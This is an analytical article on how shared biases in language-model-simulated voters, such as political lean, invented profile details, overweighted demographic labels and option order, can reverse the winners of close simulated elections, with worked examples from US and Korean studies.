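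National elections tend to be closer. Among the 65 contests with more than five million voters, Devauchelle and colleagues found an average margin of 7.1 points. Small margins were the most common, and larger ones became rarer at a roughly exponential rate. Under that distribution, about 43 percent of elections have a margin below four points. If a two-point bias is as likely to favour the loser as the winner, it flips about 22 percent of all elections. The normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points has a similar average margin, 8 points, but fewer extremely close results.

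A forecast for a single election can also supply the density. Using information available two months before the 1992 US election, the 1998 model put the Democratic share of the popular vote at 51.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. With 92 million expected voters, the chance of an exact tie was about one in 13.3 million. A two-point bias amounts to 1.84 million votes, so it would have had about a 14 percent chance of reversing the popular vote.

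These figures are all for contests whose closeness is uncertain. Once polls show that a race is close, the narrow distribution applies and the risk is nearer to one in three.

### Random misreadings of individual votes

Mathematicians have studied a different way for errors to reverse a majority. Suppose voters toss coins and the simulation then misreads each vote independently with probability e, giving it to the other side. In a large electorate the majority changes with probability

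arccos(1 − 2e) / π

which is about 25 percent when e is 15 percent. Even with e at 1 percent, the majority changes about 6 percent of the time. Peres, in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority*, gives a short geometric proof of this classical result. In a large electorate, the true margin and the misread margin behave like two normal variables with a correlation of 1 − 2e. We can picture the true margin as the horizontal position of a random point in a plane, and the misread margin as the position of the same point along an axis turned by an angle α, where cos α = 1 − 2e. The two margins have opposite signs only if the point falls in one of two wedges of angle α. Every direction is equally likely, so the chance is 2α out of a full circle of 2π, or α/π.

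Adding voters does not eliminate this probability. According to *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (2014), the correction for a finite electorate shrinks as 1/√n, so the formula becomes more accurate as the electorate grows. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that equal error rates shrink a lead without reversing it.

When a million voters choose by coin flip, A's share typically differs from 50 percent by only about 0.05 points. Misreading 15 percent of the votes shrinks that difference to 0.035 points and adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.036 points. The error is then about as large as the remaining lead, so it can reverse the result. In a 51 to 49 vote, the same misreadings leave the majority 0.7 points above 50 percent, almost 20 times the random error, so the winner practically never changes.

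If the true share has a standard deviation of 5 points, a simulation that misreads 15 percent of a million votes at random produces the wrong winner in about one contest in 300. A shared bias of two points produces the wrong winner in about one in six, although it causes a net loss of only 2 percent of the votes.

Random error also makes little difference to the effect of a bias. An appendix to the 2004 paper deals with disputed counts, such as Florida's in 2000, where recounts and lawsuits can decide a near tie. Gelman and colleagues replace the sharp threshold at 50 percent with a gradual one, so that A's chance of being declared the winner rises from zero to one over a range of true vote shares. If that range is narrow compared with the uncertainty about the vote, the pivotal probability stays the same. By a similar argument, when random error blurs the threshold in a simulation, a bias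 of b points against A still lowers A's overall chance of winning the simulated vote by about b × f(50).

### When the simulation shows a narrow lead

So far the bias was known and the true share uncertain. Someone reading a simulation has the opposite problem. They can see that A has 52 percent of the simulated vote, but they do not know the bias. Let s be the simulated share of the leader, μ the average bias towards the leader and σ the standard deviation of the bias, all in points of share. If the bias is normally distributed and the simulation is large enough for random error not to matter, then

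probability that the simulated winner is wrong = Φ(−(s − 50 − μ)/σ)

If a simulation gives option A 52 percent of the vote, and the bias towards A has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3.5 points, there is a probability of about 28 percent that the bias exceeds 2 points and A's true share is below 50 percent. If similar simulations have favoured the leading option by an average of 2 points, the expected bias accounts for A's whole lead, and the probability of a wrong winner rises to 50 percent.

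| Simulated share of the leader | Chance of a wrong winner, average bias 0, standard deviation 2 | Average bias 0, standard deviation 3.5 | Average bias 2 towards the leader, standard deviation 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 31% | 39% | 61% |
| 52% | 16% | 28% | 50% |
| 53% | 7% | 20% | 39% |
| 55% | 0.6% | 8% | 20% |
| 60% | practically 0% | 0.2% | 1% |

In the case with 61 percent, the option that is behind in the simulation is more likely to be the true winner.

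A standard deviation of 3.5 points is not an especially pessimistic assumption, because it is about the size of the typical error in ordinary election polls. The three GPT-3 errors that Argyle and colleagues measured have a larger root-mean-square, 4.4 points of share. Running more simulated voters barely helps. At a share of 52 percent, going from a thousand simulated voters to a million reduces random error, but lowers the chance of a wrong winner only from 30 to 28 percent.

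The formula also treats every true share as equally plausible before the simulation runs. If earlier evidence suggests a close race, a simulated lead is more likely to be the result of bias. Suppose that before the simulation we expected A's share to be around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. After a simulated result of 52 percent, the best estimate of A's share is 51.3 percent, and the chance that A actually lost is 32 percent. If the earlier standard deviation was 2 points, the best estimate falls to 50.5 percent and the chance of a wrong winner rises to 39 percent. Earlier evidence that A is comfortably ahead lowers the chance of a wrong winner.

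### Votes decided through districts

In many elections the total vote does not determine the winner. American presidential candidates compete for 538 electoral votes, and nearly every state gives all of its electoral votes to its winner. One person's vote decides the presidency only if that person's state is tied and the state's electoral votes determine the national result. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2012), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the probability of this happening a week before the 2008 election. It was about one in 60 million for the average voter and one in 10 million in the states where a vote mattered most, such as New Mexico and Virginia.

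Districts make coin-flip elections more sensitive to random misreadings. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) considers a country with as many districts as each district has voters, where the arccosine formula applies twice. Misreading 15 percent of the votes changes the winner in about 25 percent of the districts. These wrong districts act like misread votes at the national level, so the national winner changes about 34 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent under a simple majority. With realistic margins, large districts would rarely flip this way.

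A shared bias can flip several large districts at once, all in the same direction. If nine of 50 states (18 percent) are within two points of an even split, a two-point bias typically moves four or five of them to the same candidate. Independent errors in each state would move some states each way, and the shifts in electoral votes would partly cancel.

The 2016 US presidential election shows how small a decisive bias can be. Donald Trump won Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8, fewer than 78,000 votes in all. Hillary Clinton needed all three states to win the presidency, because if she had won only two, Trump would still have had a majority of the pledged electors. An otherwise exact simulation that moved 0.4 points of vote share from Trump to Clinton in each of the three states would have produced the wrong winner. Reversing the national popular vote, which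 Clinton won by 2.1 points, would have taken a bias more than twice as large.

The probability that all three states flip depends heavily on whether they share the same bias. Suppose the bias in each state averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2 points. Michigan then has a 48 percent chance of flipping, Pennsylvania 43 percent and Wisconsin 42 percent. If the biases are independent, all three flip about 9 percent of the time. If a single bias affects all three, any bias large enough to flip Wisconsin also flips the other two, so all three flip 42 percent of the time.

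Errors in real election forecasts fall between these extremes. For 1992, Gelman and colleagues estimated a national error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a regional error of 2.5 points outside the South, and a separate error of 3.5 points for each state. The combined standard deviation is about 5 points, and half of the variance is common to all states in the same region. Neighbouring states such as Michigan and Wisconsin would therefore flip together more often than if their errors were independent, but less often than under a single shared bias.

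## Where the shared error of simulated voters comes from

Shared bias can come from the model, the profiles or the wording of the question. To find its source, researchers change one part of a simulation, keep the rest the same and measure how much the vote share changes.

### The model's political lean

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, measured how far simulated US elections lean towards one party. For each state s, they subtracted the real Republican share of the two-party vote, R(s), from the simulated share, P(s). They then averaged over the states, weighting each by its electoral votes, E(s):

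bias metric = Σ E(s) × (P(s) − R(s)) / Σ E(s)

A negative value means the simulation favours the Democrats. A second measure, the weighted absolute error, ignores the direction of each state's error. If the two measures are equal in size, the errors in all states favour the same party.

The simplest prompt described each voter by demographic details such as age, ethnicity, income and place of residence. The second version added the party platforms and the candidates' biographies. The third worked in two steps, in which the model first judged how liberal or conservative the person was and then voted with that judgement added to the profile. These are the results for 11 competitive states in 2024:

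| Model and prompt | Bias metric (points of share) | Weighted absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, demographics only | −21.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o, with platforms and biographies | −26.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4o, two steps | −3.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, demographics only | −20.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, two steps | −5.4 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 72B, two steps | −9.5 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, two steps | −14.6 | 14.6 |

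The two-step prompt removed 86 percent of GPT-4o's bias, but the remaining three points were still too large an error for close states. GPT-4o gave Donald Trump 47.9 percent in Pennsylvania, 48.9 in Michigan and 44.4 in Georgia, and he won all three.

An average lean near zero can also hide large errors in individual states. For 2020, the two-step prompt left GPT-4o with a bias of only 0.3 points, but the absolute error was 5.2 points. The simulation made some states too Republican and others too Democratic, and it gave two of the 11 competitive states the wrong winner. All four models date from 2024, so these error sizes describe older models.

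Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, found a lean in models of the same generation without giving them any profiles. They used the models' almost daily predictions during the 2024 campaign of the share of voters who would view Kamala Harris favourably. All nine model configurations overestimated this share. The median prediction was about 60 percent, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o's was above 80 percent. Internet access did not reliably reduce the error. The errors for Trump were smaller and went in both directions. Favourability is not the same as a vote, but the result suggests that part of the Democratic lean in simulated elections is present in the models before they are given profiles.

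More recent models can lean the same way. In the simulation by Duan and colleagues, every run overestimated the Democratic vote share for 2024, even though each simulated voter was shown the two candidates in both orders.

But researchers can't just assume a Democratic lean and subtract it. When Yu and colleagues used profiles from the 2016 ANES survey, GPT-4o with the demographics-only prompt gave the Republicans 63 percent, compared with 48 percent among the respondents. Even two releases of one model can favor different candidates. In *FlockVote*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated Georgia's 2024 vote with two versions of Qwen-Max, released about five months apart, and gave both the same neutral summary of the candidates' positions. Trump led by 10 points with the April version, while Harris led by 16 with the September one. They used the April version for their main results and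 call that choice "fortuitous".

A lean moves the total most when many voters have profiles that are weak predictors of how they vote. Changes to the prompt reduced the progressive vote among Kang's simulated moderates from 97 percent to about half, which lowers the overall progressive share by 16 to 23 points, depending on how many voters count as moderate. The new prompt instructed moderates to compare both sides fairly, so their even split may result more from that instruction than from any information the model has about Korean moderates.

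### Profile details written by a model

Surveys and censuses seldom contain everything a researcher would like to put in a profile, and a language model can easily invent the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested how this affects a simulated election. They created 1,000 people for each US state and described them in four ways:

1. Age, sex, race and similar facts from census data, with nothing written by a model.
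2. The same facts plus income, education, occupation and industry, which a model chose from the census's own categories.
3. All of this plus political affiliation, leisure preferences and other personal traits in the model's own words.
4. A free description that a model wrote from the basic census facts.

The plain census profiles came closest to the real 2024 result. As the model wrote more of the profile, the simulated vote moved further left, until every state voted Democratic. That sweep occurred when Llama 3.1 70B was used both to write the profiles and to simulate the votes. The researchers found the same drift for 2016 and 2020, although those results were presumably in the models' training data. The bias persisted when they used six models to simulate votes from one another's profiles. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the Democratic sweep may not recur with current ones.

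Unlike the model's own lean, invented details bias the result before any simulated voter answers, by changing the mix of people, P(B) in the silicon-sampling formula. Suppose that 51 of 100 people are Republicans, 49 are Democrats and everyone votes for their own party. If a model fills in missing affiliations and labels two of the Republicans as Democrats, the Democrats win 51 to 49, even if each profile looks plausible on its own and every simulated voter votes exactly as a person with that profile would.

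Li and colleagues also found that the language of the profiles became more positive and more subjective as the models wrote more. Perhaps models tend to describe people agreeably, and a model given an agreeable description of a voter then answers as a progressive would. Outside elections, more invented detail also made simulated people more likely to prefer an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, and the humanities to science and engineering. There were no human answers to compare with these, so the size of the error is unknown. Prompts that called for neutrality made no substantial difference.

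### Demographic labels that count for too much

True details can bias a total as well, if the model gives them too much weight. Qi and colleagues simulated the respondents of three ANES surveys, 10,912 people in all, from their race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. The profiles left out party affiliation, which would have made the task much easier. These are the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.6, where a minus sign means that the simulated Democratic share was too low:

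| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy | 82% | 83% | 85% |
| Error among men (points) | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Error among women | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
| Error among voters with at most a high school education | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |
| Error among all voters | −2.6 | about 0 | −3.1 |

American men do vote more Republican than women, but the simulation made the gap about three times its real size. The errors for men and women cancelled in 2016, but in 2020 the error for men was three times as large, and the total came out about three points too Republican.

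We can work out when such exaggeration changes the total. Suppose a simulation multiplies each group's distance from some central share c by a factor k. Then

total error = (k − 1) × (true total share − c)

If c equals the true total, the errors cancel however large k is. For 2020, Claude exaggerated the gender gap by a factor of 3.6, so a centre 1.2 points from the true total is enough to produce the 3.1-point error.

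To test whether the labels caused the errors, Qi and colleagues removed them from the 2020 profiles one at a time. Without the education label, Claude's largest error for any education group fell from 10.9 to 3.9 points and its average error from 4.8 to 2.1, so the overall vote share was probably off by about two points or less. But removing race made the Democratic share among Black voters 18.5 points too low, when it had been within a point of the truth. If Black voters are a tenth of the electorate, that error alone shifts the overall share by almost two points.

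Removing gender made the estimates for men and women more accurate but probably made the total less accurate. The larger of the two groups' errors fell from about 11 points to 6.2, and the average of the two fell from 7.1 to 5.4, so the smaller error was 4.6. The simulated gender gap was now only 1.3 times the real one. Both errors must have been in the same direction, because opposite errors of this size would have made the gap about three times the real one. The errors therefore no longer cancelled, and the total must have been off by about five points instead of three. Keeping gender may be better for predicting the winner, even though it makes the estimates for men and women less accurate.

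None of these deletions changed Claude's individual accuracy by more than half a point.

Instructions to treat groups fairly were no more reliable. Qi and colleagues told the models not to under-represent the preferences of each voter's racial or ethnic community. Claude's error for Native American voters in 2020 then rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points, though that group had only 89 respondents. A longer prompt, which separated this instruction from the evidence about the individual, reduced Llama 3.1's overall error for 2016 from 4.7 to 0.4 points but increased Claude's overall error for 2020 from 3.1 to 4.7.

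Earlier models had similar problems. In the GPT-4o simulation of 2020 by Yu and colleagues, simulated men preferred the Republicans by almost 48 points, while real men preferred them by 2. The two-step prompt, which relied on the voter's inferred ideology, may have worsened another exaggeration, in which simulated conservatives and liberals crossed party lines less often than real ones do. A logistic regression on that inferred ideology alone accounted for 91 percent of the variation in simulated votes, against 44 percent for real voters (both figures are a pseudo R-squared, which only roughly measures the share explained).

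Adding a label to the voter profiles can also correct a winner for the wrong reason. When Zhou and colleagues simulated the 2020 election without education in the profiles, they got the wrong winner in Wisconsin. Adding education corrected this, and they concluded that it improves accuracy. But in Georgia, adding education lowered the simulated Republican share from 45.4 to 41.9 percent, when the true share was 49.9 percent. It also moved the share further from the truth in Michigan and California. Education apparently shifted all these states towards the Democrats, which corrected the winner in Wisconsin because the Democrats had won there.

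### Do simulations exaggerate group differences or flatten them?

Some studies report that simulated people are too alike, and others that simulated groups differ too much. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues gave ChatGPT the profiles of ANES respondents. According to Qi and colleagues' summary, the average opinions were about right, but the answers varied much less than real people's. In their own study, Qi and colleagues found exaggerated differences between groups.

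These findings are compatible, because people within a group can become more alike while the groups move apart. Suppose men and women are equally numerous, and 45 percent of men and 55 percent of women vote for A. If a simulation gives A 30 percent of men and 70 percent of women, the gap grows from 10 points to 40, but each sex becomes more uniform. The variance of a yes-or-no vote is p(1 − p), where p is the share voting for A. The average variance within the groups therefore falls from 0.2475 to 0.21, while the variance between them rises from 0.0025 to 0.04, so the total stays at 0.25.

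For *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, published in September 2026, Pew Research Center repeated three of its surveys of American adults with simulated respondents, using Claude Opus 4.6 and extended profiles. Among Hispanic adults, 42 percent of real respondents and 97 percent of simulated ones said they were likely to follow the football World Cup. Among everyone else, the shares were 25 percent of real respondents and 22 percent of simulated ones. The simulation widened the gap between the groups from 17 points to 75 and removed nearly all disagreement among Hispanic respondents. If Hispanic adults are 15 percent of the population, the two errors together raise the national share by almost six points.

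Simulations can also make group differences too small. When Qi and colleagues removed race from the profiles, the model had too little information to reproduce how differently Black Americans vote. It seems simulations tend to exaggerate differences along some labels in the profile, especially gender, and to understate differences that depend on something the profile leaves out.

### The order and wording of the options

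*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of order with a vote on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs in Zurich. In an earlier experiment, 180 students had chosen among 24 city projects, each costing 5,000 or 10,000 francs. Yang and colleagues had 180 simulated voters each pick five projects from the same list. They then reversed the list, and in another run they kept the order but reversed the projects' ID numbers.

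The researchers compared the collective rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. With Llama 2, the tau between the rankings from the original and reversed lists was −0.2, which means they were nearly unrelated. GPT-4's ranking changed less when the list was reversed, but reversing the numbers moved some of its lowest-ranked projects up. Since the budget pays for only 6 to 12 projects, such changes could easily affect which ones are funded. The individual voters' explanations sounded convincing in every version, and the problem became visible only when the researchers counted the votes.

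Yang and colleagues expected projects at the top of the list to benefit, but found no such pattern. Order can also affect human voters, but they had no measurement of that effect. Both models are long outdated.

The effect is smaller but still present in a current model. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports two studies in which Jev, the decision model that Duan and colleagues also tested, chose between pairs of statements in both orders. In each study, the order changed the winner in about 9 percent of pairs. In the first study, most of these changes favoured the statement shown second, which produced a bias of about 3.6 points. In the other study, the changes nearly cancelled out, leaving a bias of 0.3 points. If every simulated voter sees the candidates in the same order, a bias of 3.6 points against the leader reverses a 53 to 47 vote.

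Jev has a documented tendency to favour the first option, but the opposite happened in the first study, so a fixed correction would have increased the error. Putting each option first for half of the simulated voters is safer because it removes the average effect of order, whatever its direction.

Even the order of the candidates' names in the answer form can affect a simulated vote. Zhou and colleagues asked a model for the probability that each simulated voter would choose Trump, Harris or neither. The model gave one elderly woman in Pennsylvania a 50 percent chance of voting for Harris when Trump's name came first, and a 50 percent chance of voting for Trump when Harris's name came first.

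Wording had a larger effect in that study. Harris's support in Pennsylvania ranged from 36.2 to 58.6 percent across eight neutral versions of the background text, some more detailed than others. Every simulated voter reads the same text, so they share any error it introduces. The model dates from April 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording, but in a race within two points, even a tenth of that range could change the winner.

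### Too few undecided voters

Pew Research Center's simulated surveys missed the human results by 12 points on average. That average covers all kinds of questions, many with more than two answers, so it isn't directly comparable to an error in a two-way vote. Some of the error arose because the simulated respondents were too ready to take a side. On opinion questions that offered "not sure" as an answer, 16 percent of people chose it, compared with 4 percent of simulated respondents, even though the instructions had told the model that it was realistic not to know about certain topics.

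If a simulation gives opinions to people who have none, the total depends on which opinions it gives them. Suppose that of 100 people, 43 favour A, 41 favour B and 16 are unsure. A simulation that leaves only four unsure has to assign the other 12. If it splits them equally, A still leads by 49 to 47. If it assigns eight to B and four to A, B wins by 49 to 47. Real undecided voters also eventually choose or stay at home, but they may not split the way the model splits them. Because current models answer consistently, they are likely to put undecided people with similar profiles on the same side.

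Simulated respondents also chose the neutral answer too rarely. Pew asked whether it is good or bad for the country that some people have fortunes of a billion dollars or more. Among real Democrats and Democratic leaners, 45 percent said it was bad and 45 percent said neither. In the simulation, 86 percent said it was bad and 14 percent said neither. Simulated Republicans differed much less from real ones, with bad falling from 14 to 9 percent and good rising from 31 to 35 percent. If the two parties are equally large and we count only people who chose good or bad, the share for bad rises from 60 to 73 percent. The majority stays the same, but a 13-point error in favour of the smaller side would probably reverse the majority on a more evenly divided question.

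Models differ in how many simulated voters they assign to a third candidate or to staying home. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation of Pennsylvania, this share was more than 20 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and zero with Llama 3.2, both 2024 models.

Simulated respondents also answer factual questions correctly too often. Across 13 factual questions in Pew's surveys, real people were right about half the time and simulated respondents about 80 percent of the time. When simulated respondents did not give the right answer, they nearly always chose "not sure" rather than a wrong answer. Real voters can be confidently mistaken, which matters if their votes on a ballot question depend on a fact. For example, only a minority of American adults (34 percent) knew that European members of NATO had increased their defence spending in recent years, but a majority of simulated respondents (56 percent)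 answered correctly.

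## How simulated elections have called close races

Most published election simulations rerun past elections, so the model's training data may include the results. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* points out that such a test cannot separate a model's skill from its memory. The researchers also know the result, and may end up keeping the model or prompt that reproduces it. A rerun that misses the known winner is still informative, but one that gets the winner right may do so because of hindsight. Forecasts recorded before the count avoid this problem, but there are few of them.

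### Reruns of American elections

In *ElectionSim*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built their simulated voters from 171 million Twitter posts. They kept about a million users who had written more than 30 posts in English, and trained classifiers to infer each user's gender, age, race, ideology and party. For each state, they then sampled users whose mix of traits roughly matched the electorate's, and kept 30 posts per user as background.

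Their simulation of the 2020 presidential election got the winner right in 47 of 51 contests (the 50 states and Washington, D.C.), including 12 of 15 battleground states. But the posts run to 29 December 2020, eight weeks after the election, and some of these users had presumably written about the result. Copying the 2016 map would also have got 46 contests right, because only five states changed sides between 2016 and 2020. Three of the simulation's four misses were in battleground states, and the other was in a state that few people expected to be close.

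The samples could cause errors in close states. To match each state's electorate, the researchers repeatedly adjusted a table of voter types until its totals approached the known shares of men, Black voters, Republicans and so on. The totals usually didn't match exactly, but 888 of the 918 came within 5 percent of their targets. Errors of this size hardly matter in a safe state, but they can reverse a 51 to 49 Democratic lead. If a sample has two points too many Republicans and two points too few Democrats, and 95 percent of each party's voters stay loyal, the vote share shifts by 1.8 points toward the Republicans. That is enough to change the winner even if the model makes no mistakes about how people vote.

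In 2026, Duan and colleagues reran ElectionSim for the 2024 election. Their simulated voters ran on an early version of SII-Decision-27B, an open model that they built to return decisions directly, as Jev does. It predicted state winners correctly about as often as text-generating models did, but its errors in vote share were larger. Those larger errors did not come from poor predictions of individuals. An early version of the model matched 39.9 percent of 277,500 survey answers from real people, compared with 40.4 percent for the best text-generating model tested.

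Overconfidence is a more likely cause. Duan and colleagues gave Jev 100 problems with four possible outcomes whose probabilities follow from simple arithmetic. It picked the most likely outcome every time, but on average it assigned that outcome a probability of 89 percent when the correct figure was 36 percent. If a decision model treats voters the same way, a group that really splits 55 to 45 will vote almost as a block in the simulation. The simulation often still gets the state's winner right, but it gets the vote share wrong.

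For 2024, copying the 2020 map would have got 45 of 51 contests right, because six states changed sides. All six went to Trump, so a simulation's score depends heavily on the direction of its bias. A simulation that is exact except for giving Harris one extra point of vote share in every state gets Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania wrong. With two extra points it also misses Georgia, Nevada and North Carolina, and with three it misses Arizona. One extra point for Trump would change no state, and two would change only New Hampshire. The Democratic lean that Duan and colleagues found therefore causes more wrong calls in this election than an equal Republican lean would.

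### Six Korean elections

In 2022 Yoon Suk Yeol won the South Korean presidency by 0.73 points, and he also won Kang's simulation of that election. The average error in the candidates' shares was 2.1 points, the smallest of the five national elections Kang simulated with his main model, Qwen3. That error is still larger than Yoon's winning margin, so the correct result does not show that the simulation can reliably call a very close race.

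The other elections suggest that it was lucky. Across all five, the error in the simulated margin between the top two ranged from 4 to 27 points, with a root mean square of about 15. A method with errors of that size would pick the right winner of a 0.73-point race about 52 percent of the time. Even if its typical error were only 4 points, as in 2022, it would be right 57 percent of the time.

Kang repeated the simulations with three other models. The table gives the average error in vote shares, in percentage points, and whether the simulated winner matched the actual winner.

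| Election (true margin in points) | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 | EXAONE 4.0 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 presidential (17.1) | 13.3, right | 13.1, right | 12.5, right | 7.9, right |
| 2020 parliamentary (8.3) | 5.3, wrong | 10.8, right | 4.1, right | 5.0, right |
| 2022 presidential (0.73) | 2.1, right | 13.6, wrong | 6.4, right | 20.7, wrong |
| 2024 parliamentary (5.5) | 4.4, wrong | 5.8, wrong | 3.3, right | 1.8, right |
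| 2025 presidential (8.3) | 7.1, right | 18.8, right | 12.5, wrong | 9.6, right |

Two of the four models called the 2022 winner correctly, as many as we would expect from coin tosses. Qwen3 had the smallest average error over the five elections, 6.5 points, but called only three winners, while DeepSeek-R1 called four with an average error of 9.0 points. The Democratic Party won all of these elections except 2022, so always predicting that it would win would also have been right four times out of five.

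The prompt also helped to produce a near tie. To correct the 97 percent progressive vote among simulated moderates, Kang had described them in the prompt as about equally likely to vote for either side. He also set the electorate at 26 percent progressives, 48 percent moderates and 26 percent conservatives. With the new prompt, 45 percent of the moderates chose Lee Jae-myung, Yoon's rival in 2022. If all progressives vote for Lee and all conservatives for Yoon, Lee's share is

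0.26 + 0.48 × 0.45 = 47.6 percent

which is exactly what he received from the 5,000 simulated voters. The whole simulation comes down to a single number, the split among moderates. A prompt that steers this number towards one half will do well in an election that really was almost tied. For 2025, the same model sent 74 percent of moderates to Lee despite the instruction. The formula then gives 61.5 percent, close to the simulated 61.3 and far from the 49.4 percent that he won.

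The number of correct winners did not show whether the new prompt was an improvement. Kang compared it with a bare instruction to pretend to be a Korean voter with certain demographic traits. Across five elections and two models, each prompt produced the right winner seven times out of ten, but the average error in the vote shares was 36.8 points with the bare instruction and 7.1 with the new prompt. The bare instruction mostly produced progressive landslides, which give the right winner most of the time when progressives usually win. With that instruction, both models missed Yoon's victory.

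The simulated winner of the 2025 presidential election depended on the model. Qwen3 gave Lee 61.3 percent against his conservative rival Kim Moon-soo, while EXAONE, a model from the Korean company LG, gave him 41.6 percent. Lee actually received 54.5 percent of the votes cast for the two candidates, so Qwen3 overestimated his share by about 7 points and EXAONE underestimated it by about 13. Kang sees this as a reason to combine models, and averaging the two does put Lee ahead, with 51.5 percent. But in 2022 both models overestimated the conservative vote, so averaging them would not have removed the error.

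Kang also reversed a wrong result by changing the simulation's design. The conservatives had won the simulated 2024 parliamentary election when the choice was between parties. He then replaced that choice with 244 separate constituency races and named the actual candidates. This time the Democratic Party won by 124 seats to 118. In reality it won 155 of these seats and the conservatives won 86, and the simulation had the wrong winner in 79 constituencies. Naming real candidates is a sensible improvement, but Kang made it after the first version had failed, when he already knew which party should come out ahead.

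Kang's changes to the 2017 scenario had an even larger effect. Ahn Cheol-soo, a centrist who won 21.4 percent of the real vote, received 0.9 percent in the original simulation. Kang then listed him first, described his policies in as much detail as those of the main candidates, and presented the election as a three-way race. Ahn's share rose to 18.8 percent. All of this information was public before election day, but a forecaster would have had to judge how much prominence Ahn deserved without knowing the result.

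Kang reserved the local elections of June 2022 as a separate test of a method for correcting the simulation. Before any correction, Qwen3 predicted that the Democratic Party would win 12 of the 17 provinces and large cities and the conservatives five. In fact the conservatives won 12 and the Democratic Party five, and the conservatives led the national party vote by 10 points. EXAONE predicted the totals correctly but got two of the 17 contests wrong, one in each direction. The main model predicted the winning side in three of the six elections.

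### Forecasts of the 2024 presidential election

In *GA-S³*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) date their forecast to 25 July 2024, four days after Joe Biden left the race, and cite an August paper submission as proof. Their system represents each state's whole population with a single language-model agent instead of simulating individual voters. Each agent receives news reports and the 2020 results, keeps a running record of the population's emotions and attitudes, and predicts who will win the state.

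The forecast gave Trump 309 electoral votes, and he won 312, but it called at least four states wrong. It gave Arizona and Georgia, which together have 27 electoral votes, to Harris, and Minnesota and New Jersey, which have 24, to Trump. These errors almost cancelled, leaving a difference of three votes between forecast and result. The forecast also lists a "support rate" of 57.43 percent for Trump. This is his forecast share of the electoral votes, 309 out of 538, so it doesn't measure how close the popular vote was.

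Zhang and colleagues report that GA-S³ was 86.7 percent accurate in 15 battleground states, which would mean 13 correct calls. But their list shows three misses (Arizona, Georgia and Minnesota), so the correct figure is 80 percent. They make the same mistake for ElectionSim's forecast of the 2024 election, which also missed three states. A third forecast on their list, by Yu and colleagues, missed five.

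The next table compares these forecasts with the true margins. It leaves out Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Ohio and Texas, where the margins exceeded 10 points and all three forecasts were right. The last column gives the results of FlockVote, the simulation by Zhou and colleagues, which covered only seven of the states shown.

| State | Winner and margin (points) | Bias in share needed to flip it (points) | GA-S³ | ElectionSim | Yu and colleagues | FlockVote |
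|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Trump, 0.9 | 0.4 | right | right | right | right |
| Michigan | Trump, 1.4 | 0.7 | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Pennsylvania | Trump, 1.7 | 0.9 | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Georgia | Trump, 2.2 | 1.1 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| New Hampshire | Harris, 2.8 | 1.4 | right | right | right | – |
| Nevada | Trump, 3.1 | 1.6 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
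| North Carolina | Trump, 3.2 | 1.6 | right | right | wrong | right |
| Minnesota | Harris, 4.2 | 2.1 | wrong | right | right | – |
| Arizona | Trump, 5.5 | 2.8 | wrong | right | right | right |
| Virginia | Harris, 5.8 | 2.9 | right | right | right | – |

Eleven of the twelve wrong calls gave Harris a state that Trump won. This fits the Democratic lean of other simulations from that year, although Trump won most of the close states, so there were more chances to err in that direction.

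A uniform lean does not explain the pattern, however. All four simulations got Wisconsin right, where a bias of less than half a point towards Harris would have flipped the result. ElectionSim got Wisconsin right but Nevada wrong, so its bias towards Harris must have been at least a point larger in Nevada. State-specific errors like this add to any shared bias.

One state can also change the winner of a simulated election. ElectionSim's list of results has Trump ahead in eight of the 15 states and Harris in seven, but the accompanying text reverses these numbers and describes a slight Democratic advantage. If the list is right and the remaining states voted as they actually did, Trump would have had 272 electoral votes, two more than he needed. If Harris had led in any one of his eight states instead, she would have won.

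### Six out of seven swing states

FlockVote has the best score in the table. Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 voters in each of the seven swing states with an April 2024 version of Qwen-Max, whose training data cannot include the election result. The simulation predicted that Trump would win six of the states, and he won all seven.

In a simulation of Nevada by Zhou and colleagues, Harris won by 0.17 points. They call this forecast "almost spot on", but Trump won the actual vote there by 3.1 points, so the simulated margin was off by about 3.3 points. In a run for Georgia, the same model gave Trump a 10-point lead, which was almost 8 points too large, but the state counts as a success because the error favoured the candidate who won.

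The simulated lead in Nevada was so small that minor changes to the simulation could have reversed it. Changing the order of the names in the answer form swapped the elderly Pennsylvania voter's 50 and 30 percent chances of voting for the two candidates. In a simulation of 1,000 voters, one such swap moves the margin by 0.04 points, so five would have been enough to give Nevada to Trump. A new random draw of 1,000 profiles could easily have done the same.

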